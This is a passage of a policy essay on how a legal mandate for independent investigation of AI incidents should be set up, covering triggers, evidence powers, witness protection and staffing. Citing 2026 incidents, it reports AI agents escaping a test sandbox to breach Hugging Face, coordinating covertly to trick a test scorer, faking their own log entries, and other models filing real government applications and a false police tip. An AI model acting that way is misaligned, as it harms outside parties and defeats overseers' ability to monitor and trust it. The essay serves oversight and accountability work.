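The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because GovAI wants many reports but would reserve independent investigation for serious incidents. The main disagreement is over what investigators may do after opening a case. If the law strictly limits them to one incident, they cannot examine whether another developer has the same fault or whether officials ignored an earlier warning. It would be better to make cases fairly hard to open and then let investigators follow the causes to other companies and agencies, provided they explain in writing how each new demand relates to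 the original incident.

### Training, testing and internal use

The AI Kill Switch Act shows how easily a drafter can exclude the event that prompted the law. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately provoking a system to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

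The exemption has a sensible reason. If a tester asks an agent to break into a mock server and the agent succeeds, the test has worked. Developers who had to report every such result might test less or make their tests easier.

The law can deal with this by asking whether the conduct reached outside the test environment, instead of whether the model had been released. An attack on the mock server would then be an ordinary test result, and an attack on anyone else's server would be a possible incident. The statute should also specify that an instruction to attack a test target does not extend to anything outside the test. OpenAI described the Hugging Face test as one that "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", so a developer in its position could otherwise argue that its agents had only followed instructions.

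A mandate limited to products would also exclude a company's most capable model if the company kept that model for its own research.

### The regulator's conduct

Markey's bill covers the conduct of developers as well as breakdowns in regulatory oversight, coordination and incident response. The Hugging Face case shows why a mandate should cover both. According to GovAI, California officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an outside investigation. A body limited to developers could not investigate whether California set its threshold too high, which is an important question about this incident.

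In the United States, no federal agency regulates the safety of advanced AI, so if the mandate referred to "regulatory oversight", an official could say there was none to examine. A safer mandate would list functions: receiving incident reports, testing models, advising on their release, and warning the people affected. The list would cover CISA, NIST and the White House's Super Intelligence Force, even if a later administration renamed them. Congress would also have to decide whether a federal board may demand files from state offices, which receive many of the reports.

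The ROOT CAUSE Act would place its board inside CISA, an agency whose conduct the board could end up investigating. CISA helped to write the federal guidance on control incidents and takes companies' reports of cyber incidents.

### Who has priority

NTSB investigations take priority over those of other federal agencies, as PolicyRisk notes, which helps stop other proceedings from delaying the work or compromising evidence. Under federal law, however, the FBI takes the lead if the attorney general, after consulting the NTSB's chairman, finds signs that an intentional crime caused the accident. The NTSB may still continue its own investigation.

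An AI body would need a narrower exception. Deliberately breaking into a computer is usually a crime, so prosecutors could treat almost any intrusion by an agent as a possible offence by its operator. If suspicion alone were enough, the Justice Department could take over most of the body's cases. The law should require some evidence that a person, and not just the agent, intended the act.

Priority matters less for server logs than for aircraft wreckage, because two teams can each work from an exact copy of the logs. It matters more for interviews, because a witness who has just spent a day with prosecutors will probably say little to anyone else.

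National law cannot settle which country leads an investigation when more than one has a claim to it. In aviation, an international convention gives the lead to the country where the accident happened and lets the country where the aircraft was built send a representative. AI has no such agreement, even though agents running on a company's servers in one country can easily break into a system in another.

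### Four events of 2026

Four recent events show how much depends on the trigger. Hoefer and TechRadar give most of the dates.

In June, OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare health scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company notified his government on 10 September, through a general email inbox. TechRadar counts 84 days from the breach to the notification, which would date the breach to about 18 June.

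Between May and August, an Anthropic model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's website. It was supposed to complete a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load and the model found the real one. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised.

On 18 July another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic took 72 days to notice, and the department heard about it in early October. In the fourth event, AI agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, software that anyone may read and reuse. GovAI's brief lists this attempt among incidents from the months before 18 September.

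The table applies three triggers to these events. The harm threshold uses the limits from the Belfer workshop. The control-incident trigger uses the federal definitions and includes near misses. The discretionary trigger lets the body choose cases by severity, safety significance and the chance of improving safety more widely. PolicyRisk gives these as the NTSB's criteria for choosing cases outside aviation. The entries in the last column are judgements.

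| Event | Harm threshold | Control-incident trigger | Discretionary trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, June | Not met on the known facts | Met | Strong case |
| Test visa applications, May to August | Not met | Met | Fair case |
| False police tip, 18 July | Not met | Met | Fair case |
| Malicious code attempt, before 18 September | Not met if the attempt failed | Met, at least as a near miss, if nobody instructed the agents | Strong case |

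None of the four incidents meets the harm threshold, but the control-incident trigger covers them all, including the visa applications and the police tip, where the agent used a public channel and apparently did not hack anything. The discretionary trigger could also cover all four, but an understaffed body would probably start with the foreign government's portal and the open-source project, since many other products may depend on the project's code. It might then examine the visa applications and the police tip together, because in both a test reached real public services.

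Markey's bill would cover these events less well than the control-incident trigger. The police tip seems to fall outside it, and so does the Medicare portal if the board may look only at American systems. The visa applications reached a federal website, but lawyers could argue over whether filling in a public form is a hack. The attempt on the open-source project is the most likely to qualify, as a near miss or as a weakness in the supply chain.

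### How the trigger sets the workload

A mandate to investigate every incident can overwhelm investigators. The Belfer workshop's text estimates that a $20 million threshold would produce roughly 50 cyber investigations over five years, or ten a year. European authorities received 41,502 reports of data breaches in the second half of 2018, and the text expects similar rules to produce a comparable number in the United States. At those rates, the threshold would trigger an investigation of about one breach in 8,000.

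Nobody has an equivalent count for AI. A TechRadar article found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October, and that about half of the incidents reached an outside party. The article's own tally of incidents is over 80. If those four-month rates held for a year, there would be about 90 cases by the first count or 240 by the second.

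The number of cases open at any time equals the number that arrive each year multiplied by the years each one takes. The table assumes that a full investigation takes 18 months.

| Cases investigated | New cases a year | Open at once |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber incidents costing $20 million or more | 10 | 15 |
| Disclosed AI incidents that reached an outside party | About 45 | About 68 |
| All disclosed AI incidents | About 90 | About 135 |
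| All incidents in the TechRadar author's tally | At least 240 | At least 360 |

These rates come from one unusual period and could fall as developers repair their test environments. They could also rise, because the counts include few near misses and depend on what companies notice. Either way, a new body could not fully investigate every control incident.

The law could still require developers to notify the body of every control incident and near miss. It could oblige the body to investigate deaths and the largest losses, and let it choose among the rest. If the body published a short reason each time it declined to investigate, outsiders could see whether it was avoiding difficult cases. The duty to investigate severe harm should apply whatever the cause, so that it covers deliberate misuse, which the definition of a control incident leaves out.

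Investigators can also study many events together. In the early 1990s the NTSB looked into why improvements in aviation safety were levelling off, which it could not have learned from any single crash. An AI body could likewise study incidents in which test machines had live internet access by mistake, a fault that TechRadar names as one source of Anthropic's incidents. One study of that fault might be more useful than a dozen separate reports.

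### Signs of a bad mandate

Some faults are visible in a bill before anyone sets up the body.

- The developer alone decides whether an event counts. The body will then never see the events that the company misjudged or preferred to call minor.
- Investigators must know the cause before they can open a case. An agent that acted on its own and one that obeyed a hidden instruction may look identical until somebody has read the logs, so reasonable suspicion should be enough.
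- One party can block every case. If opening an investigation takes a majority vote and three of five members belong to the president's party, they can protect the administration. Letting any two members open a case would prevent this, though it would also allow some partisan investigations.
- Coverage depends on today's prices. The AI Kill Switch Act applies to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and, for operators offering them to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year. A new model has no previous year, and training costs may fall while the danger does not.
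- The law asks the body to find out who was to blame as well as what went wrong. Engineers will treat its interviews as the first stage of a lawsuit.

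## Getting the evidence and protecting those who give it

In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The crew landed safely. The NTSB had the power to demand evidence, but some of what it needed no longer existed. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the latest two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time, so it recorded over the whole flight. Boeing could find no record of who had last removed and refitted the panel at its factory, and the factory's security cameras had overwritten their footage of the work.

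Evidence about an AI agent can easily disappear, and the company under investigation usually holds nearly all of it. Investigators therefore need powers they can use quickly and people inside the company who can explain the records.

### Five powers, in order of use

Investigators first need a preservation order, which forbids a company to delete or alter the material listed in the order. It has to arrive within hours, because the staff who contain an incident may destroy traces of it as they work. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach, its responders spent the first hours of 20 July 2026 shutting down six workloads that the agents had created, disabling 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages, and removing 22 administrator accounts. They also wiped and reinstalled servers that they knew the agents had compromised. This was sensible security work,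 but an investigator would want a copy of every disk and account record first. GovAI recommends a standing rule on what developers must preserve. Such a rule would cover the period before anyone notices that something is wrong.

The next power is entry, which for the NTSB means access to the crash site. For an AI oversight body, entry would mean working inside the developer's computer systems and running its own searches, because a developer that wrote the searches would decide what the investigators see.

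A subpoena for records comes next, and it can go to other companies as well as the developer. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of those credentials, and said its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. By comparing records, the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same event. With a subpoena, an oversight body could make that comparison even if both companies were unwilling.

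Compelled interviews work best after investigators have read the records and can ask about particular decisions. Logs may show when an alert went off, but only the person on duty can explain why it seemed unimportant. The NTSB lets each witness bring one representative, who may be a lawyer.

The last power is to test the system itself. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes that after an incident, a government agency should get extensive "black-box" access, to give the system tasks and observe what it does, and some "white-box" access to its internal workings. Current tools cannot reliably extract the reason for a model's output, so Ortega values white-box access mainly for speeding up the black-box tests. His proposal covers only released models, so it would not have applied to the main model in the Hugging Face breach.

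Investigators need to repeat tests on an AI agent many times because the same agent can behave differently each time. If it misbehaves in one run out of 100, they need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once. They also need to run the tests in a sealed environment, since reproducing the misbehaviour might otherwise cause a second incident.

### What there is to collect

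Developers publish little about how long they keep internal research records, so the periods in the table are estimates based on ordinary engineering practice. A particular company may keep its records for a longer or shorter time.

| Evidence | What it can show | Likely life without a preservation order |
|---|---|---|
| Saved model versions | How the model behaves when investigators run it again | Years for a released model; days to months for versions saved during training, which take up a lot of storage |
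| Agent logs and messages | What each agent did, and in what order | Weeks or months; minutes if a reset wipes the agent's workspace |
| Reasoning traces (the text a model writes to itself as it works) | What the agent was apparently trying to do | As long as the logs, if the developer stores the traces at all |
| Training settings | Which behaviour the developer rewarded | Usually years, because engineers keep old versions of their code |
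| Evaluation scores | What the developer knew about the model, and when | Years for the scores; often much less for the full records behind them |
| Staff messages | Who saw a warning and what they decided | Anything from a day to indefinitely, depending on the company's deletion settings |

The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs to be kept for at least six months, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. The rule would not normally cover an experimental model in a laboratory.

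The records most easily lost are often the most useful. Evaluation scores will probably still exist a year later, but they may do little to explain why 700 agents joined an attack. A preservation order should list agent logs, reasoning traces and staff messages first. It should also specify the exact model version, because a developer may retrain the model soon after an incident to stop it from misbehaving again, and the retrained version could pass every test.

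### Borrowing the company's engineers

No investigating body employs an expert on every engine, valve and flight computer, so the NTSB uses a party system, in which the companies and agencies involved in an accident lend technical staff to the investigation. After an airline crash, the parties usually include the airline, the aircraft and engine makers, and the pilots' union. An NTSB investigator leads each working group, and the party staff help examine the wreckage and check the factual record. Parties may also propose findings in writing, but they do not help write the analysis or decide the probable cause. The rules bar lawyers, insurers and anyone who represents people claiming damages.

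The system gives the NTSB expertise it could not afford to hire, and it gets safety information to manufacturers quickly. It also creates a conflict of interest. The companies that know most about a crash are often the ones victims will sue, and their staff can draw attention to explanations that spare their employer. When the NTSB asked the RAND Corporation to review its work in the late 1990s, RAND warned about this conflict and urged the agency to use outside experts more.

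Disagreement among the parties is a partial safeguard, since a pilots' union, for example, has good reason to challenge a manufacturer that blames the crew. The NTSB can also punish a party that breaks the rules, though it may need that party's help. In June 2024, after a Boeing executive discussed the panel investigation with journalists, the NTSB stopped sharing its investigative information with the company but let it remain a party.

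A body investigating an AI developer would depend even more on the company for evidence. A developer's research systems are mostly private, and few outsiders know how they fit together. No union represents the engineers as pilots' unions represent crews. But other organisations would have reason to contest a developer's account, including the victim of a break-in, the cloud company that hosted the agents, and the maker of any software the agents exploited. In the Hugging Face case, JFrog made that software and worked with OpenAI to reproduce the flaws and check the repairs.

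The party system could work for AI if investigators excluded employees whose own decisions were in question and copied the raw data before any party's staff handled it. Publishing each party's written submission would let outsiders see what the company argued for.

### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI agent can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. After the attack, it brought in staff from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, to examine the agents' behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that in late July METR had called for independent researchers to investigate serious incidents like this, or at least to review the developer's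 investigation.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices for their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate through a shared software store. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, which OpenAI had not intended.

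These findings were specific and embarrassing to OpenAI, and the company deserves some credit for allowing them. But it also set the terms.

- It chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the researchers read dated from 7 July or later.
- The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs were all outside the scope.
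- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The researchers had quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning in their private version, and OpenAI limited the public one to 30.
- The researchers could ask for data and speak to staff, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.
- They could not run the research model responsible for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

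METR took no fee, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and they admit that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right of entry would not face this pressure, because it would not need an invitation.

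### Why the choice of data mattered

The researchers began with about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and soon received about 200 more. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion. During their second visit, the researchers took 15 messages about the attack and searched their transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found only three of those agents. OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the set contained about 30% of the relevant activity.

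On the third visit OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had. The set came from a simple search for every agent that had interacted with the main message board. This time the researchers traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and linked six more to agents in the set. One miss in 100 is statistically consistent with the researchers having missed up to about 4.7% of the messages, so the sample supports their claim to have covered well over 95% of them. Parts of many transcripts were still missing.

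The fuller data changed the findings as well as the level of confidence. The researchers learned only on the third visit that some agents had successfully faked entries in their own logs. They found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. These cases were small experiments, but the researchers could not rule out better-hidden ones. They also looked for agents planning to doctor their reasoning traces and found none, so the traces may have been more trustworthy than the logs.

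OpenAI deserves credit for the third visit, since it could have published after the first. But outside investigators should not need the company's permission to find out that they have seen less than a third of the evidence.

### What the outsiders could not examine

The largest gap concerned people's conduct, and OpenAI's own report shows why that mattered. By 26 May, agents were using the software store to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and going online without permission. On 27 June a security alert led responders to agents using the store as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the store. They took it offline, preserved its contents and blocked the flaws they had found. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July,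 and four days later agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet understand the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. A safety investigator would want to know what the on-call staff told their managers on 27 June, who approved the restart, and whether anyone objected, but the outside researchers had no mandate to ask.

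On 10 September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models. An OpenAI spokesperson responded by pointing to the company's "extensive investigation" and published report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). The earlier Cyber Safety Review Board, which had no subpoena power, would also have depended on what OpenAI chose to share.

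Legal powers would have closed some of the gaps but not all of them.

| What the outsiders lacked | Would legal powers have helped? |
|---|---|
| Events in May and most of June, and after 13 July | Yes. The body would choose its own period |
| Staff decisions after the early warnings | Yes, through interviews and staff messages |
| The main research model | Yes, if the body had a safe place to run the preserved copy |
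| Control over what to publish | Mostly. The law would still protect some trade secrets |
| Exact times of the agents' actions | Partly. OpenAI retrieved 20 on request but said it lacked the time and computing power to recover them all |
| Messages on other companies' services | Partly. A subpoena reaches only companies within the court's jurisdiction, and only data they kept |
| The 3–4% of activity lost when workspaces reset | No. Only better logging beforehand could have saved it |
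| True versions of the log entries that agents had faked | No, unless the developer kept a separate log that the agents could not reach |
| Enough people to read the evidence | No. This takes money and staff |

The shortage of readers could get worse as a body's powers grow. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. One of the agents doing the reading overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. One described an agent's malicious request to change Hugging Face's code without making clear that the request was deceptive.

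The researchers saw no specific instance of deliberate deception by their AI analysts, but could not rule it out. An oversight body could reduce this risk by running a model from a different developer on its own computers and having people check random samples. An oversight body without AI help could not have read this evidence in the same time.

### How an agency can narrow access

Government agencies can obstruct an investigator too, even one with clear legal rights. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to examine safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. The board can issue subpoenas but can only make recommendations to the Secretary of Energy.

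In May 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which instructed its staff and contractors on how to deal with the board. The order interpreted "public health and safety" as the safety of people outside a site's boundary, which excluded workers inside it. It put many lower-hazard facilities beyond the board's routine reach and let officials withhold documents written before a decision was final. It also gave the department more control over what contractors told the board.

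The department said it was clarifying roles and making its dealings with the board more efficient. The board replied that an internal order could not reduce rights that Congress had granted, and it held public hearings. In December 2019 Congress amended the law to give the board "prompt and unfettered access" and to confirm that the board's work covered employees and contractors. The department revised its order in 2020, but the two sides did not sign an agreement on working together until 2022, almost four years after the dispute began.

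The department caused this trouble by changing the instructions its staff followed, without having to defy a subpoena. A small agency is unlikely to take a cabinet department to court over every missing document. An AI regulator could do the same by ruling that drafts of its model evaluations were off limits, or that "incident" covered only events involving released products.

The founding law can make this harder. It should let the investigator decide what is relevant, give it access that includes drafts and internal advice, and allow employees and contractors to speak to it without asking permission. It should also let the investigator go straight to a judge, who must rule within days, because an AI agent's logs may not last long. Aviation investigators can often wait for a court because wreckage lasts longer.

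### Protecting what witnesses say

Investigators can compel a witness to attend but not to be candid. The usual way to encourage candour is to protect evidence, though the United States and England protect different things.

Section 1154 of Title 49 of the US Code bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report in a civil lawsuit for damages over that accident. The NTSB's regulations narrow this rule to the board's own report, which contains its analysis and finding of probable cause. Courts may still admit the factual reports that individual investigators write. The NTSB also publishes much of its evidence, often including interview transcripts. The law therefore mainly keeps courts from deciding lawsuits based on the board's conclusions, and does little to keep witnesses' statements secret.

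England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates risks to patients, gives witnesses much more protection. It can enter premises, demand documents and require people to answer questions. In return, the Health and Care Act 2022 generally bars it from disclosing what it gathers, and makes unauthorised disclosure a crime. Courts, employment tribunals and professional regulators cannot ordinarily use its final reports to decide who was at fault.

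The English protection has exceptions. The chief investigator can pass on information to deal with a serious and continuing danger to patients, and prosecutors can use it against someone who lied to the investigators. Anyone else who wants the material must persuade the High Court that the interests of justice outweigh the harm to patient safety and to future investigations.

Witnesses may not always need the stronger English protection, since aviation staff talk to the NTSB knowing that their words may become public. But they work in an industry with strong unions and a long habit of reporting mistakes. AI engineers often hold shares in their employer and have signed confidentiality agreements. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit documents to take away the vested shares of departing employees who refused to promise not to criticise the company. An AI investigator would probably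 need rules closer to England's, a ban on retaliation, and a clause that cancels any private agreement not to speak to it.

### An industry scheme without legal protection

Part of the AI industry has proposed its own way to share evidence. In August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) for public comment, as the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) announced. The alliance has more than 120 members, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike. SAFE participants would have to disclose certain incidents involving AI agents and keep detailed records of them, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

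Under the draft principles listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, reports would be confidential and cover near misses, members would promptly notify any organisation affected, and no single company could control the findings. One security executive told the magazine that near misses would be the most valuable part, because nobody publishes cases where an agent tests a boundary and fails to cross it.

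The draft offers no legal protection to a company that reports, and a private alliance could not grant any. *What the evidence list actually defines*, a blog post by the company TinyFish, compares SAFE with the Aviation Safety Reporting System. There, pilots and others report mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes the reporter's identity, and the FAA waives fines for accidental violations reported within ten days. Crimes, accidents and deliberate violations get no such protection. SAFE reports would go to the alliance itself, and a court could presumably order members to hand them over.

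The companies with the most to report may also be absent from the alliance. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are not on its list of members, according to a security vendor's post, *TechRound interviews Secure.com CEO on the future of AI security*. All three already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 that covers weaknesses in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities.

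The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* argues that companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or giving rivals an advantage. It therefore proposes keeping voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting, and leaving most near misses to voluntary sharing. The forum's members would benefit from that arrangement, but the worry about candour is reasonable. A legislature could address it by protecting voluntary reports while keeping mandatory ones.

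Anonymity works much better among hundreds of thousands of pilots than among half a dozen leading AI developers, so copying the aviation scheme would not be enough. Anyone in the field would know where a report about an unreleased model that ran thousands of agents at once came from. For AI, limits on how others may use a report matter more than removing the company's name.

The federal government is designing a separate process for developers to report breaches to officials. Hoefer notes that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, in charge of it. A company's lawyers will want to know whether those officials can pass its report to prosecutors.

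### The objection from victims and prosecutors

Victims can fairly object that protecting evidence helps the people who harmed them. A hospital that loses its records to a runaway AI agent cannot see inside the developer's systems. If an engineer tells investigators that managers ignored three warnings, that statement could decide the hospital's lawsuit, but the law would keep it out of court. Prosecutors have a similar complaint, because the best account of a crime may be in a file they cannot open, or a suspect may claim that the prosecution's case grew out of protected testimony.

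A British case shows how a court can decide which of an investigator's evidence to release. In August 2015 a vintage jet crashed on to a road during an air show at Shoreham, killing 11 people. The police asked the High Court for evidence held by the Air Accidents Investigation Branch, Britain's counterpart to the NTSB's aviation staff. In 2016 the judges released cockpit film that had existed before the investigation. They refused to release the pilot's statements to investigators, because disclosure would discourage others from speaking openly. Prosecutors still charged the pilot with manslaughter, and a jury acquitted him in 2019.

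The same distinction would suit AI. The law should protect what an investigation creates, such as interviews, notes and drafts, but not logs, saved models or staff messages that existed beforehand. Those records should stay unprotected even if the company gives them to the investigators, so that victims and prosecutors could still demand them directly from the developer. A preservation order would stop the developer from deleting records before victims or prosecutors ask for them, which might not be until a year later. Protection should also not give anyone immunity, so that an engineer who sabotaged a safeguard could still go to prison on other evidence.

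This does not fully answer the objection, because some victims will lose cases they would have won with a protected statement, and most of the benefit of the engineer's candour will go to other people. A legislature could help these victims by letting a judge release a statement when the harm was grave and no other evidence exists. Each release would slightly weaken the promise made to the next witness, so judges should release statements rarely.

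### Trade secrets, lawyers and classified material

Developers will say, sometimes rightly, that the evidence reveals how they build their models. In the Hugging Face report, OpenAI removed details of how it had trained and used the research model and of how the agents' workspaces reset. A rival could learn something from these details, but they are also relevant to the causes of the incident.

The NTSB's statute lets investigators obtain trade secrets and lets the agency publish them when public safety requires it. Unless the delay would be dangerous, the agency must first tell the company and let it comment, but the company cannot block publication. OpenAI, by contrast, had the final say over what METR and Redwood could publish. An AI body should also withhold instructions for exploiting a flaw until the software's maker has fixed it.

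Model weights need more care, because a thief who copied them would have the model itself. Investigators will seldom need their own copy, since they can usually run tests on the developer's premises, on a machine they control with no outside connection.

Legal privilege may be harder to deal with than trade secrets. A company's lawyers often hire the security firm that investigates a breach, which lets the company argue that the firm's report is confidential legal work. OpenAI says it retained outside experts, including CrowdStrike, to assist its lawyers. In 2020 a US federal court rejected this argument from the bank Capital One and ordered it to give a report by the security firm Mandiant to customers suing over a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report anyway. A statute could avoid years of such disputes by requiring developers to give investigators the technical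 facts of an incident, whoever collected them, while keeping the lawyers' advice private.

An AI oversight body might be unable to investigate some incidents at all because the evidence is classified, for example if an agent broke into a military network or a developer was testing a model for an intelligence agency. The nuclear safety board has staff with security clearances, but the Secretary of Energy can deny information to anyone who lacks a clearance or has no need to know. An AI body would need cleared staff and a secure place to work from the start. It would also need someone outside the agency concerned to settle disputes, since officials can use classification to hide an embarrassing failure.

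Readers should at least be able to tell when secrecy has affected a report's conclusions. Wijk and colleagues negotiated a statement on the first page of their report that discloses whether OpenAI removed anything important to the conclusions beyond what is marked in the text. An oversight body could put a similar statement on every report and name the company or agency that insisted on each important omission.

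## Appointing, staffing and funding the body

An investigative body's legal powers are not secure if the people who use them can easily be dismissed. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, the closest digital precedent for an AI oversight body, worked for less than three years before a new administration dismissed all its members. Since January 2025, bodies with stronger legal foundations have also lost members or the ability to vote. In June 2026 the Supreme Court removed much of the protection against dismissal that Congress used to rely on.

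### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021, after Russian spies broke into federal agencies' networks through a corrupted update from the software company SolarWinds. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board*, a paper from the Atlantic Council think tank, describes how the board worked. About half the members came from government bodies such as the FBI and the NSA, and the rest from companies such as Google, Palo Alto Networks and Verizon. All kept their regular jobs. The board had no subpoena power. It met when the president or the homeland security secretary asked it to, or when agencies formed a joint emergency group after a major attack.

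Its first report, in July 2022, covered a flaw in Log4j, free software used in a vast number of products. The board found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before it became public. DFRLab considered the report's recommendations notably broad. The second report, in August 2023, covered Lapsus$, a criminal group that tricked its way into large companies. Some experts asked why the board had chosen a group the industry had already studied.

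The board never reviewed the SolarWinds attack, although Biden's order had asked it to start there. Officials said Log4j was a better use of its time. Outside commentators suspected that the board skipped SolarWinds because a review would have embarrassed the government, or because it could not do one without subpoena power. Nobody has proved either theory, but a board cannot easily dispel the suspicion that it is sparing the government embarrassment when the administration chooses its cases and half its members come from federal agencies.

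The board's third review, its best, examined how hackers entered the email accounts of senior US officials through Microsoft's cloud service in 2023. Heather Adkins of Google, the board's deputy chair, withdrew from the review because her employer competes with Microsoft. The 2024 report concluded that "Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and requires an overhaul". It also found that Microsoft had learned of the intrusion from a customer (Rosenzweig 2026, *Quo iisti CSRB?*). So part-time members without subpoena power could write a blunt report about a powerful company, at least when the company cooperated.

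### Attempts to make it permanent

In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security sent Congress a draft law, CISA's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board*. It would have let the board open its own cases by a two-thirds vote and issue subpoenas. Only federal members could have voted on a subpoena, so a company executive on the board could not have used one to get a competitor's records.

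The draft would have made the board permanent but given it little independence. The homeland security secretary would have appointed up to 20 members, picked the chair from among the federal ones, assigned the staff and decided how much of each report to publish. Members from outside government would have served unpaid for two years at a time. The draft did not restrict dismissals. The board could have subpoenaed evidence from Microsoft, but not from government bodies such as the agencies that Microsoft's failure exposed.

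Three witnesses testified to senators about the Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2024 (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *The Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2024). Tarah Wheeler, who runs a security company, compared the board to a crash inquiry conducted by the head of the FAA, Boeing's chief pilot and a Delta Air Lines executive. She wanted full-time investigators in an independent agency, and thought the board should get subpoena power only after that change. John Miller, of a technology trade association, said its members disagreed about whether companies should have seats on the board.

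Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council defended some industry membership, arguing that a board whose members had no possible conflict of interest would be too far removed from the systems it investigated to be useful. He proposed a core of full-time members, with substitutes for anyone who had to withdraw. But the NTSB's party system is a better solution for a field with as few large companies as AI, because it brings in company engineers without giving their employers a vote.

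Congress did not pass the draft. On 21 January 2025, the first full day of Trump's second term, his administration disbanded the board in the middle of its review of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks. Rosenzweig notes that the public never got an independent account of that attack. When he wrote in November 2026, after a week of failures at Microsoft, the FAA, JPMorgan Chase and the NSA, there was still no replacement to investigate them. CISA, where the ROOT CAUSE Act would put its new board, had had no leader since January 2025.

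### Bodies with a founding statute

A president cannot abolish a body by executive order if a statute created it, but statute has not protected members from removal. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes and can only advise, resembles the body that AI would need. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members. That left one member, and the board needs a quorum of three to act.

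In May 2025 Trump dismissed Alvin Brown, the NTSB's Democratic vice chairman, although the law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The NTSB also needs three members for a quorum, but it still had four and kept operating. The National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers and unions, lost its quorum when Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox, and it could not decide cases for most of 2025. The ABA Journal describes the removals as part of a campaign to replace leaders seen as liberal with loyalists. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports similar dismissals at agencies that deal with workplace discrimination and unsafe products.

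In 2025 the White House asked Congress to defund and close the Chemical Safety Board. Trump's first-term budgets had proposed the same, but Congress funded the board each time, and did so again for 2026. Even so, investigators with other job offers may leave before Congress votes. The board also had only one member for more than a year from 2020, because nobody had filled the other four seats.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

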